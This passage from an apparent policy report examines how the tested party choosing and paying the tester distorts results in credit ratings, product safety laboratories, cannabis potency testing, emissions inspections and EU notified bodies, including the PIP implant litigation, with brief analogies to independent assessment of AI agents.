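Efing and Hau tested the commercial motive more directly by asking whether an issuer received better ratings from the agencies to which it gave more work. They measured "shared business", the value of an issuer's structured debt that an agency rated in the twelve months around each deal. Between 1999 and 2011, for example, Bank of America gave S&P 76 per cent more of this business than it gave Fitch, the third large agency, while Royal Bank of Scotland gave the two equal amounts. The main sample had 1,404 deal-agency pairs from 672 mostly European deals. To compare whole deals, they converted each tranche's rating into the extra interest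 that investors usually demanded at that rating, and averaged it across the deal.

A rise of one standard deviation in shared business, roughly a fourfold increase, was associated with a 41 per cent improvement in the rating measure. For a typical deal, this is a fall of 4 basis points from an average of 10. The 41 per cent is an approximation that comes from treating a logarithmic coefficient as a percentage, and an exact conversion gives about 35 per cent. The calculation allowed for loan quality, protections such as insurance, and fixed differences between issuers. The effect was stronger for complex deals with many tranches and in the boom years of 2004 to 2006. Both results fit the predictions of the models of ratings inflation described earlier.

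Efing and Hau also made a simpler comparison between all the deals an agency rated and those of its largest clients. They measured the share of loans that were at least 90 days overdue about nine months after the deal closed.

| Agency | Share of deal below AAA, all deals | Share of deal below AAA, largest 10% of clients | Overdue loans, all deals | Overdue loans, largest 10% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
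| Moody's | 33.1% | 26.1% | 1.24% | 1.44% |
| S&P | 35.0% | 28.2% | 1.60% | 1.90% |
| Fitch | 24.2% | 19.9% | 1.58% | 1.92% |

The share below AAA absorbs losses before they reach the AAA tranche. The largest clients needed a smaller share below AAA even though more of their loans were overdue. But the figures for overdue loans cover far fewer deals.

The method detects only relative favours, so it would miss any inflation that benefited every client equally. It also cannot rule out that an issuer took more work to an agency because that agency already liked its deals. Investors would be misled either way, but a remedy that stopped agencies from courting clients would not stop clients from seeking out lenient agencies. There is separate evidence that S&P mixed client relations with rating work. Efing and Hau quote a 2004 memorandum, cited in the US Justice Department's case against S&P, under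 which managers responsible for client relationships were to be consulted on rating criteria.

### Whether more agencies help

Regulators and legislators long hoped that competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the growth of Fitch, an old but small agency that merged with a British rival, IBCA, in 1997 and bought two more agencies in 2000. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Between the first and second halves of the sample, its share rose from 17 to 42 per cent in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 per cent in air, water and truck transport. This variation let Becker and Milbourn test whether ratings by S&P and Moody's changed more in industries where Fitch's share had grown more.

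The incumbents' ratings rose where Fitch's share was higher. In one estimate, an increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share went with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five. With controls for each company's finances, the figure was closer to one in nine, and for individual bonds about one in seventeen. Ratings also became less informative about default: S&P's speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as its investment-grade companies to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

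Ordinary shopping is an unlikely explanation, because S&P and Moody's rated nearly every bond anyway. Becker and Milbourn think competition made a good reputation less valuable, since rivals would take some of the future business it brought. Fitch did not choose its industries at random, so something else about them might have lowered the quality of ratings there. But Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's growth and industry profits or demand for debt, and they got similar results when they predicted Fitch's later share from its 1995 share alone. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, however, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings. The finding on corporate bonds is therefore contested, and it may not hold in other markets. Becker and Milbourn cite work on ratings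 of insurers, where the content of the ratings improved because a second agency entered the market.

In CDOs, the evidence for harmful competition is more direct. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that agencies raised their ratings when a competitor used more lenient assumptions. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P also defaulted more often than those rated by only one. If issuers had only been shopping among agencies that held to their own standards, a second AAA should have been a sign of safety. Investors paid extra for the second rating, but it protected them less than they thought.

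### When investors pay

Investor-paid agencies never disappeared completely, so researchers can compare them with issuer-paid agencies. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, whose subscribers pay. Moody's changed its ratings less often but was slower to recognise companies heading for default, even after the study allowed for its preference for stable ratings. Rapid Ratings was also better at ranking companies by risk. But the two agencies differ in more than who pays them, so some of the gap may come from their methods.

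Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, avoided part of this problem by following a single issuer-paid agency, S&P. Xia compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, began to cover it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to changes in credit risk after coverage began. According to a CFA Institute summary of the paper (2014), the market also reacted more strongly to S&P's rating changes. However, Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, and it may have begun covering them just as investors were starting to watch them more closely.

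If both Xia's result and Becker and Milbourn's are right, the effect of a new competitor depends on who pays it. Fitch competed with S&P for fees from the same issuers and could win business by being lenient. Egan-Jones, whose clients were investors, could not take S&P's clients by giving them generous ratings, but it could publish a lower rating that made S&P look slow.

Investors seem to know that issuer-paid ratings can be too high. In *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, Badoer, Demiroglu and James found that investors charge a company higher interest when its issuer-paid rating is above its investor-paid one. The paper discloses that James had worked as a paid expert for S&P in litigation over structured products, and says this work did not affect the analysis.

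A newer study, Qin and Zhou's *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (2025), is less favourable to investor payment. It compared Egan-Jones with three issuer-paid agencies. S&P's corporate bond ratings were stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, while Fitch's were less strict and had similar or lower accuracy. Qin and Zhou conclude that neither form of payment reliably produces stricter or more accurate ratings. Four agencies are too few to separate the effect of payment from other differences between them. But the issuer-paid agencies differ enough from one another that the payer is clearly only one influence on quality.

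Investors also have a stake in ratings. A fund that may hold only investment-grade bonds can be forced to sell after a downgrade, so it may prefer ratings that change slowly. Becker and Milbourn note that investors who already own a bond may want its rating to stay high, particularly when accounting rules make them report its market value. An investor who has bet on a fall in price wants the opposite. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) discusses this problem in connection with Egan-Jones, where the SEC's findings concerned clients' long and short positions, which gain when prices rise and fall respectively. These pressures may partly cancel out when an agency has many subscribers on both sides of the market, but not necessarily when it has a few large ones.

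### Disclosure, assignment and rotation

After the financial crisis, the United States relied mainly on disclosure. The SEC adopted new rules in 2014, and most took effect in June 2015. Agencies must publish information about their methods and assumptions with each rating and report how their past ratings performed. The rules also ban combining sales work with rating work, which addresses the kind of arrangement described in the S&P memorandum. An older rule, 17g-5, lets registered agencies that the issuer did not hire see the data behind a structured product, so that they can rate it unsolicited. This is aimed at the secrecy that made shopping possible, but those agencies would not be paid for the work.

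Disclosure leaves the issuer's choice of agency in place, and the evidence since the crisis suggests that the conflict of interest has persisted. In *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025), Herpfer and Maturana found that agencies are slower to downgrade a company when the downgrade would raise its borrowing costs, especially if the company is one of the agency's most profitable clients. S&P and Moody's had by then settled with the US government over their ratings of mortgage securities, but the settlements did not end the practice. This weakens the argument that penalties (L in the inequality) are enough.

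During the debate on the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the US financial reform law, Senator Al Franken proposed a more radical change, in which a board would choose the agency that produced the first rating of each structured product. The Senate passed the proposal, but section 939F of the final law replaced it with a study followed by a conditional duty. According to the law firm Chapman's summary, *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, the SEC had to implement the board unless it decided that an alternative would better serve the public interest and investors. A 2011 SEC notice describes the section as requiring any resulting system to prevent the issuer, sponsor or underwriter from choosing the agency for the initial rating.

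SEC staff sent their report to Congress in December 2012. The law firm Orrick lists its three options as an assignment system, changes to rule 17g-5, and other ways of paying agencies that would reward accuracy. The staff warned that under an assignment board, issuers could still shop for additional ratings and publish them beside the assigned one. Some agencies might also refuse to take part, and even with broad participation the existing agencies might stay dominant. The report recommended a roundtable of supporters and critics without choosing among the options. The SEC held the roundtable in 2013 and has not adopted an assignment rule. Section 939F made this easy by leaving the SEC to judge whether a rule was necessary or appropriate.

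The staff's first objection is weaker than it looks, because investors who could see an assigned BBB beside a purchased AAA would know more than if they saw the AAA alone. The assigned rating would help less where a regulation allowed investors to rely on the higher one. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas 2023) makes a better objection. It agrees that shopping inflates ratings but disputes that ending it would make them accurate. An agency with guaranteed work has no reason to please issuers with high ratings, but it also has little reason to hire good analysts. The board could send more work to agencies with better records, but bond ratings take a long time to check. Becker and Milbourn note that an agency often rates a bond ten or even twenty years before it matures. A board assigning testers of AI agents could judge them sooner if it had some of their tests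 repeated.

The European Union chose a limited form of rotation. Regulation 462/2013 covers re-securitisations, which are securities backed by other securitised debt, as many CDOs were. After four years, an agency may not rate new re-securitisations backed by assets from the same originator. It must then wait as long as its contract lasted, up to four years, before rating them again. Small agencies are exempt. The European Commission had proposed rotation for issuers much more generally, but legislators narrowed it. Re-securitisation shrank drastically after the crisis, so researchers have little evidence from the rule about whether rotation works.

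In principle, rotation reduces R, the future profit a tester would lose by being strict, because the contract will end whatever the tester reports. But the issuer still chooses the successor, so an agency hoping to be chosen next has a reason to seem accommodating. With only three large agencies, a client also soon returns to the same ones. Rotation among neutral hosts for AI agents would have the same problem unless there were several competent hosts.

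The same EU regulation requires issuers of structured products to hire at least two independent agencies. Griffin and his colleagues found that CDO tranches with two AAA ratings defaulted more often than those with one, which is a reason to doubt that the rule helps while the issuer chooses both agencies. As Fazeli notes, authorities in Europe and the United States have also made it easier for new agencies to enter the market, which could make ratings worse if Becker and Milbourn are right about competition.

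### Private ratings in 2025 and 2026

The market is still highly concentrated. According to an Egan-Jones press release citing the SEC's annual report, S&P accounted for 50 per cent of 2.11 million ratings and Moody's for 31.7 per cent, leaving 18.3 per cent for Fitch and all smaller agencies. Egan-Jones has an obvious interest in pointing out this concentration. These figures are shares of all ratings, which can differ from shares of new business in a particular product. The SEC (2025) reports new-business shares separately for asset-backed securities, mortgage securities and corporate loan pools.

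Smaller agencies have found more opportunities in private credit, where companies borrow directly from investment funds and other lenders instead of selling public bonds. *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (Callahan, 2025) gives the SEC's definition of a private rating as one that a registered agency sends to the issuer or a limited number of others but does not publish. Insurers are among the main users of these ratings. The disclosure remedy depends on outsiders seeing a rating and comparing it with others, which they cannot do when the rating is private.

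Insurers are also a poor check on inflated ratings. A higher rating can reduce the capital an insurer must hold against a loan, so insurer and borrower may both prefer a generous rating. Cole and Cooley's objection to regulators' reliance on ratings applies here.

In June 2026, The Royal Gazette reported a new study finding that ratings in the $1.8 trillion private-credit market systematically understate risk (*Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*, 2026). Regulators had begun to worry earlier. A consultation response published by ESMA (2026), the EU's securities regulator, attaches several *Financial Times* reports on the subject. One, from October 2025, covers a warning by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, that ratings of private loans may be "systemically" inflated. Another, from March 2026, covers the SEC's questions about a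 rating agency active in private credit.

The agencies dispute the charge. KBRA (2026), one of the smaller agencies, compared its private and public ratings and found them about equally stable over their lifetimes, with stability scores of 96.1 and 96 per cent. Private ratings made up 9.8 per cent of the ratings it had assigned since 2011, and the share has grown recently. Equal stability is some evidence that KBRA does not treat private clients differently after the first rating. It is weak evidence of accuracy, because a rating that was initially too high and never changed would also count as stable.

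Egan-Jones, the investor-paid agency in Xia's study, is now one of the busiest in this market. Stenlund (2026), in *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen*, reports that it issued more than 3,200 ratings for private deals in 2025 with about 25 analysts. That is roughly 128 per analyst, or one every two working days. Its founder, Sean Egan, defends the business and likens the firm to Tesla. In August 2026, after an SEC decision about its registration, Egan-Jones published a response describing its "path to registration".

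## Accreditation and ownership rules: product safety laboratories

Product safety laboratories work under closer supervision than rating agencies do. Accreditation bodies check their competence periodically, some regulators restrict who may own them, and a laboratory that breaks the rules can lose the right to issue recognized certificates. In most of these schemes, though, the manufacturer still chooses and pays the laboratory.

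### What each safeguard changes

Most schemes rely on ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. An accreditation body examines a laboratory's methods, equipment, staff and records before accrediting it for specific tests. An accredited laboratory should make fewer mistakes, which lowers q, the chance of an honest false pass in the shopping formula. It could also lose its accreditation, which raises L, the loss it would suffer if caught, in the inequality D + R > p × L.

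The standard also has a clause on impartiality. According to *4.1 Impartiality*, an online guide to the clause, a laboratory must not let commercial, financial or other pressures compromise its impartiality, and must keep looking for risks to it. NIST's *Impartiality*, an entry in a US government glossary of forensic terms, reproduces the standard's definition, which requires that conflicts of interest either do not exist or are resolved so that they do no harm. The drafters adapted this definition from a standard for certification bodies and dropped "independence" from its list of related terms. Independence could hardly be a requirement, because a manufacturer's own test department can also hold ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation. Under this clause, a client's fees are a risk for the laboratory to manage and do not disqualify it. An assessor can ask whether staff earn a bonus for each pass, which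 would be part of D, but will find no record of a client's unspoken threat to leave.

Laboratories also compare their results with one another through proficiency tests. The organiser sends the same material to many laboratories and scores each answer with

z = (x − X) / σ

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the reference value and σ is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a score beyond 3 in either direction is a failure. If the reference value is 18 per cent and σ is 0.8, a laboratory that reports 18.8 scores 1, and one that reports 20.6 scores 3.25. The exercise exposes faulty equipment and poor technique. However, a laboratory usually knows which samples come from the organiser, and no client is waiting for a good result. It can score well and still be generous to the people who pay it.

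Follow-up visits make faults more likely to be discovered, but mainly those that show up in the records. An assessor reading a test report cannot tell, for example, whether the manufacturer sent a specially prepared sample.

Ownership rules address a gain that the inequality left out because it assumed that the laboratory and the maker were separate firms. In the earlier example, with a client worth $300,000 and a possible loss of $2,000,000, a false pass was profitable if the chance of discovery was below 15 per cent. If the maker instead owned the laboratory and would lose $1,000,000 when a failed test delayed a launch, a false pass would be profitable at any chance of discovery below 50 per cent.

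None of these safeguards reduces R, the future business that a laboratory stands to lose by being strict. Accreditation may even strengthen the client's position, since a maker can switch accredited laboratories and still get an equally useful certificate. A highly competent laboratory can lose clients this way as easily as a mediocre one.

### Three American rules on ownership

OSHA formally calls the laboratories it recognises Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories. Before 1988, its rules named particular laboratories, chiefly Underwriters Laboratories (UL) and Factory Mutual. OSHA's *Safety Testing or Certification of Certain Workplace Equipment and Materials* (1988) deleted the names and defined a category that other laboratories could apply to join. Under the rule as reproduced in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal rules), a laboratory must be independent of the employers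 who must use the equipment, as well as of its makers and vendors. It must also inspect the use of its mark in the field and report its findings without bias.

OSHA has read the independence requirement fairly narrowly. OSHA (1995) explained that an organisation financially independent of makers, vendors and users must do the analysis and make the decision. Makers' fees evidently do not count against that independence. A laboratory that does both itself can use the maker's own test data. This avoids duplicate work, but it may let the maker decide which results the laboratory sees.

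Even the ownership requirement is somewhat flexible. OSHA's *Curtis-Straus LLC* reports a provisional finding that a laboratory seeking to renew its recognition was not completely independent, based on its ownership and organisation. Under OSHA's policy, though, a laboratory exposed to commercial or financial pressure may in some cases keep its recognition. OSHA does revoke recognition in other cases, as it did for Applied Research Laboratories in February 2008 (ISHN, *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory*, 2008).

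A 2008 law requires third-party testing of children's products, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) accepts some laboratories that belong to manufacturers. CPSC's *Requirements Pertaining to Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2013) explains that a laboratory owned, managed or controlled by a manufacturer can qualify if the Commission makes formal findings about its protections against undue influence. The CPSC calls these laboratories "firewalled", and the first it accepted included in-house laboratories of Mattel, whose 2007 recalls of toys with lead paint had helped bring about the law.

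A firewalled laboratory must show the CPSC how it will protect its results from the maker's influence and how it will immediately report any attempt at influence. Unusually, the CPSC also places duties on the makers that pay for tests. Company officials must state in writing that undue influence is unacceptable, and the relevant employees must complete training on it and sign to confirm this. If anyone at the company tries to hide or influence a result, the company must report it. CPSC's *Audit Requirements for Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2012) made periodic audits a condition of continued accreditation.

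These duties raise p, because an employee who sees a manager pressure the laboratory knows that the CPSC wants it reported. But that employee works for the maker or for a company it owns, so reporting takes some courage. The arrangement also has advantages, since an in-house laboratory does not have to fear losing its client to a rival, and a large toy company has a brand to protect.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was worried about a different kind of owner, foreign adversaries. Before a phone or router is approved, a test laboratory measures its radio emissions, and a separate certification body reviews the report and decides. FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2025) put the share of certified devices tested in recognised laboratories in China at about 75 per cent. It also noted that accreditation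 bodies do not consider national security or trustworthiness. The FCC's own criteria had rested mainly on technical competence, according to Radio World's *FCC Adopts New Rule to Protect Comms Sector From Foreign Adversaries*. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said that trusting a laboratory like Huawei's to keep out prohibited equipment "doesn't sound like a smart bet to me", according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Votes to Block Foreign-Controlled ‘Bad Labs’*.

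The 2025 rules exclude any laboratory, certification body or accreditation body in which a "prohibited entity" holds at least 10 per cent of the shares or votes, or which it otherwise controls. Prohibited entities include foreign adversary governments, such as China's, and companies on several federal security lists. Every recognised body must certify that it complies and disclose all holdings of 5 per cent or more of its shares or votes. A body that makes a false statement loses its recognition. These limits do not apply to holdings by an ordinary device maker that is on none of the lists.

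In September 2025, the FCC (2025) began proceedings against seven laboratories, and the recognition of four others had already expired. FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026), adopted at the end of April, reported that 23 laboratories had lost recognition. Two of them, UL-CCIC and TUV Rheinland/CCIC, each combined the name of a well-known Western testing firm with that of a Chinese state-owned inspection group. The order also gave faster review to certain new technologies tested by a laboratory in the United States or in a country with a reciprocal agreement.

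On the day it adopted that order, the FCC (2026) also proposed to stop recognising laboratories in countries that have no reciprocal agreement with the United States. Neenan (2026) reported in *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment* that the commissioners approved the ban unanimously on 29 October. It takes effect in December 2028. According to Carr's figures for 2025, published in The Express Tribune's *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026), Chinese laboratories tested 82 per cent of devices and American ones about 4 per cent.

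Tom's Hardware's *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from certifying electronics* counts 126 laboratories in mainland China and Hong Kong among the 591 that the FCC recognised worldwide. These laboratories, roughly a fifth of the total, did more than four-fifths of the work. The ban also covers the 27 that are subsidiaries of Western testing firms, because it applies by location regardless of ownership. Basic tests cost between $400 and $1,300 in China and between $3,000 and $4,000 in the United States. The FCC's reasons for the ban were insecure equipment and stolen designs, and makers will still be free to choose among the remaining laboratories. Higher prices may discourage some laboratory shopping by making each extra attempt more expensive.

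| | OSHA | CPSC | FCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Workplace equipment | Children's products | Radio and electronic devices |
| May a maker own the laboratory? | No, though OSHA's policy leaves room for exceptions | Yes, if the Commission approves its safeguards | The 2025 rules exclude only prohibited entities |
| Checks after approval | Audits and renewal every five years | Periodic audits and a duty to report pressure | Reassessment at least every two years and tests on samples of approved products |
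| Who chooses and pays | The maker | The maker | The maker |

### Insurers as payers: UL and the crash tests

William Merrill, an electrical engineer, founded UL in Chicago in 1894 with money from fire insurers, who worried about paying for fires caused by electric lighting. Manufacturers came to need the UL mark to sell their goods, and by about 1917 their fees had grown enough that the laboratory no longer needed the insurers' subsidy. UL remained a non-profit organisation until 2012, when its testing business became a for-profit company. That company, UL Solutions, listed on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024. Its non-profit parent sold the shares offered and kept control.

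UL's funding had shifted from insurers, who paid for accurate warnings, to manufacturers, who paid for a mark. UL had so many manufacturers as clients that losing one mattered little, and for decades few other laboratories offered a mark of equal standing. OSHA's 1988 decision to admit competitors made it easier for clients to leave, and UL's stock market listing added shareholders, who want fee income to grow. Both changes made UL more dependent on pleasing manufacturers, though neither proves that its tests became more lenient.

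American car insurers still pay for tests themselves. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which three insurance associations founded in 1959, buys most of its test cars from dealers, crashes them and publishes the ratings. D and R are close to zero because car makers are not its clients and have no business to withdraw.

This freedom lets the institute make its tests harder. In 2012 it introduced a crash in which only the front corner of the car hits a barrier. Of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury models it tested, only three rated acceptable or better. Makers redesigned their cars, some only on the driver's side, the side tested. In 2016 the institute crashed the passenger side of seven small sport-utility vehicles with good driver-side ratings, and only one performed well enough for a good rating. Makers can still design for the test when the payer is independent, but the tester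 is free to change the test in response.

Insurers can afford this because they can all use the same crash result, which covers tens of thousands of cars on the road. They can also buy a car without anyone's permission. If the law required AI developers to carry insurance, their insurers might have to ask them for access.

### Cannabis potency

Several American states that have legalised cannabis require a laboratory to measure its THC, the main intoxicating compound, and the growers choose the laboratory. Many shops want flower with at least 20 per cent THC and pay more for it, although that threshold has no biological significance. *The frequency distribution of reported THC concentrations of legal cannabis flower products* (Zoorob, 2021) uses the threshold to look for signs of manipulation.

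If laboratories report what they measure, about as many results should fall just above 20 per cent as just below it. Zoorob analysed about 143,000 products that laboratories in Washington state tested between 2014 and 2017, and about 56,000 from Nevada between late 2017 and early 2020. Both states required laboratories to have some form of accreditation, but neither prescribed a particular method of analysis. A statistical test found about 54 per cent more results just above the threshold than just below it in Nevada, and about 19 per cent more in Washington (logarithmic differences of about 0.43 and 0.17).

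Growers could in theory have caused the jump by breeding plants to test just above the threshold. Zoorob checked this by comparing laboratories in Washington, where the data identified each one.

| Washington laboratories | Jump at 20%, all growers | Jump at 20%, growers who used both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories later suspended for irregularities | 47% | 52% |
| The state's largest laboratory | 1% | 2% |

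The same growers' results showed a suspiciously convenient jump at the two suspended laboratories but not at the largest. This suggests that the laboratories were responsible, though growers might have sent better samples to some laboratories than to others. Zoorob accepts that a jump is only circumstantial evidence and cannot show misconduct in any particular case. The two suspended laboratories had carried out about a quarter of the tests in the data, so they had built a large business before the state intervened. The largest laboratory had carried out slightly more tests, and its results showed no jump, so a laboratory could win clients without being lenient.

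A test for jumps will miss a laboratory that inflates every result by the same proportion. The analyst Kahn makes this point about laboratories whose results look normal in MJBizDaily's *Marijuana lab-testing analysis finds routine THC inflation, data manipulation*. Kahn also found signs of selective inflation of up to 50 per cent, which would put a 21 per cent THC label on flower that contains 14 per cent. Some laboratories also reported unusually many yeast and mould results just under the legal limit. These results are more serious than inflated potency figures because customers may inhale the mould.

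The commercial pressure has not eased. In MJBizDaily's *Why can't the marijuana industry shake its THC addiction?*, a producer said that buyers now want 25 per cent THC and that each percentage point raises or lowers sales by 5 per cent. Regulators have continued to find cases. Washington suspended Praxis Laboratory in 2021, alleging that it had falsified the potency of more than 1,200 samples, and Massachusetts suspended Assured Testing Laboratories in 2025 over thousands of unreported yeast and mould failures. These penalties show that L is above zero, but a laboratory can operate for years before it faces one.

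### Vehicle emissions tests

New York State licenses private garages to carry out its compulsory emissions tests. The car's owner chooses the garage and pays a price the state sets, about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere. The fee is the same whether the car passes or fails, as reformers have recommended for credit rating agencies. It is also far less than a garage could earn from other business. Service and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost more than $2,200 a year, about half of which would be gross margin.

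Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million of these tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They counted the rival stations within 0.2 miles of each one and compared pass rates after allowing for each car's make, model, age and mileage, the year and the area. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 93 per cent of cars passed anyway, that amounts to slightly more than one in a hundred of the cars that would otherwise have failed. Stations also lost business by failing cars, since owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to come back the next year.

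Stations were not located at random, so districts with many garages may differ from districts with few. Bennett and colleagues therefore examined 442 stations that seemed to test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a utility. These stations had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when other garages were nearby. Rivals also made no difference to the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners are less inclined to switch garages. Stations in their first year responded about four times as strongly to an extra rival as established ones did, although they were stricter than average where they had no rivals. These results are better explained by a fear of losing customers than by hidden differences between neighbourhoods.

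The regulator was fairly active while all this happened. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, including at least one at every station. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, so under 2 per cent of stations received either penalty that year. An annual audit was evidently not frequent or thorough enough to outweigh the value of a returning customer.

A change in the test itself had a clearer effect. The test reads a car's onboard computer, and a mechanic can cheat by erasing the stored fault codes. Erasing them also resets several "readiness indicators", which stay unset until the car has been driven some distance. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two indicators unset, but cars from 2001 onwards could pass with only one, so this method was harder to use on newer cars. Each additional rival garage raised the pass rate of the older cars by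 about 0.25 percentage points and that of the newer ones by almost nothing. Owners of newer cars could switch garages just as freely, but a rival garage was much less able to help them cheat. Part of the difference may also be that older cars fail more often, which gave garages more failures to overlook.

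## Private certifiers with legal powers: EU notified bodies

Notified bodies are product certifiers under EU law, and most are private companies. A national authority examines a candidate, designates it for certain kinds of product, and notifies the European Commission and the other member states, hence the name. Because a notified body's certificate opens the market of every member state, a lenient one can help manufacturers from anywhere in the world, unlike a lenient garage in New York, which can help only nearby drivers.

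Makers of low-risk products can usually declare themselves that their products meet the EU's rules. Makers of riskier products, such as lifts and surgical implants, need a certificate from a notified body. They can apply to any notified body in the Union that covers their type of product, and they pay its fees. Once the body has issued a certificate, the maker puts the CE mark on the product and can sell it in all 27 EU countries, none of which may demand a second approval. The maker hires the notified body under an ordinary contract, but the body decides whether the product can be sold. In the United States, a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration, makes that decision for medical devices.

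A notified body has the same reasons to be lenient as an American laboratory, and it competes with other bodies across the EU. The state that designates it may also have reasons to tolerate leniency. Suppose, for illustration, that a lenient body in a small country earns €5 million a year from foreign manufacturers, and that the bad products it approves do €100 million of harm across the EU. If 2 per cent of the EU's patients live in that country, it gains €5 million and bears €2 million of the harm. If its authority were strict, the country would lose the income but protect its residents very little, because manufacturers could get an equally valid certificate in another member state. A scandal would damage the country's reputation, which gives it some reason to be strict. OSHA does not face this conflict when it recognises American laboratories, because the workers who might be hurt are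 all in the United States.

### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

The TÜV companies, among the best-known notified bodies, originated after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in Germany in 1865, killing one person and injuring several. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). Its members paid for the inspections and would also have paid for an explosion, so they had good reason to want a careful inspector. That incentive weakened once the TÜV companies certified products whose faults would hurt other people.

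In 1997 Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants, hired TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. According to a 2023 judgment of France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843*), TÜV Rheinland was to examine the design file and assess PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and inspecting implants. It approved the quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, PIP submitted the design of its main gel implant on 25 February 2004, and TÜV Rheinland issued the certificate 19 days later.

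The approved design used Nusil silicone gel. From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with a different gel not listed in the file. Inspectors from the French health products agency discovered this when they visited the factory in March 2010, and PIP was in liquidation by the end of the month. The health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, because they might rupture early and the gel caused inflammation. About 30,000 women in France had them, and more than 18,000 had an implant taken out, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*. TÜV Rheinland had checked PIP's premises 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 without reporting a breach.

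TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) confirms that the company never tested an implant, and argues that EU rules required it only to certify the quality system. Criminal investigators later compared the gel that PIP bought with the implants it made, which TÜV Rheinland's auditors had not done. They found that purchases of Nusil gel fell sharply from 2002 and that PIP bought none in 2004, although it made about 20,000 implants that year. PIP had deleted its purchases of the unauthorised gel from the database but left the Nusil records unaltered. TÜV Rheinland's auditors inspected the purchasing department on several visits between November 2004 and February 2009, so they could have found this evidence.

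In the view of the appeal court whose reasoning the Cour de cassation accepted, an unannounced visit would also have exposed the fraud, because PIP's employees hid the other gel only when they heard that an audit was coming. Asking Nusil how much it had delivered would have exposed it too.

TÜV Rheinland told the court that matching gel to output would have meant sorting through PIP's many raw materials, its other implants and its old stocks, which no auditor does without a reason for suspicion. It added that the cumulative rupture rate of PIP's implants was about 0.04 per cent between 2002 and 2007, in line with other makers', and rose only in late 2009. The French criminal courts treated TÜV Rheinland as a victim of PIP's fraud, so the case is not an example of a certifier knowingly selling a certificate. It is not possible to tell from the judgments whether the fees made its auditors slower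 to suspect a long-standing client.

### The Schmitt ruling and the French cases

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017). Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the medical devices directive required of a notified body.

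In *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look through the manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies' work is meant to protect patients, but that national law decides whether a patient can claim damages from one.

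This rule is weak because some warning signs are visible only to an auditor who has already looked. German courts concluded that TÜV Rheinland had met its duties, and the company counts more than 240 German decisions dismissing claims, along with dismissals in Belgium, Italy and Spain. The French Cour de cassation applied the same EU ruling to the same auditors and reached the opposite result, agreeing that the mismatch between gel purchases and output was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit.

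The French litigation has been long and complicated. The table draws on summaries by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021), on the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) and on Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*.

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Commercial court, Toulon | Held TÜV Rheinland liable to distributors and patients |
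| July 2015 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | Cleared TÜV Rheinland |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | Quashed the 2015 judgment and sent the case to Paris |
| February 2021 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence, in a second case | Upheld liability, admitted 13,456 claimants and rejected 6,205 |
| May 2021 | Appeal court, Paris | Upheld liability, but only from September 2006 to April 2010 |
| 2021 | Appeal court, Versailles | Rejected the claims of more than 200 women living in Sweden |
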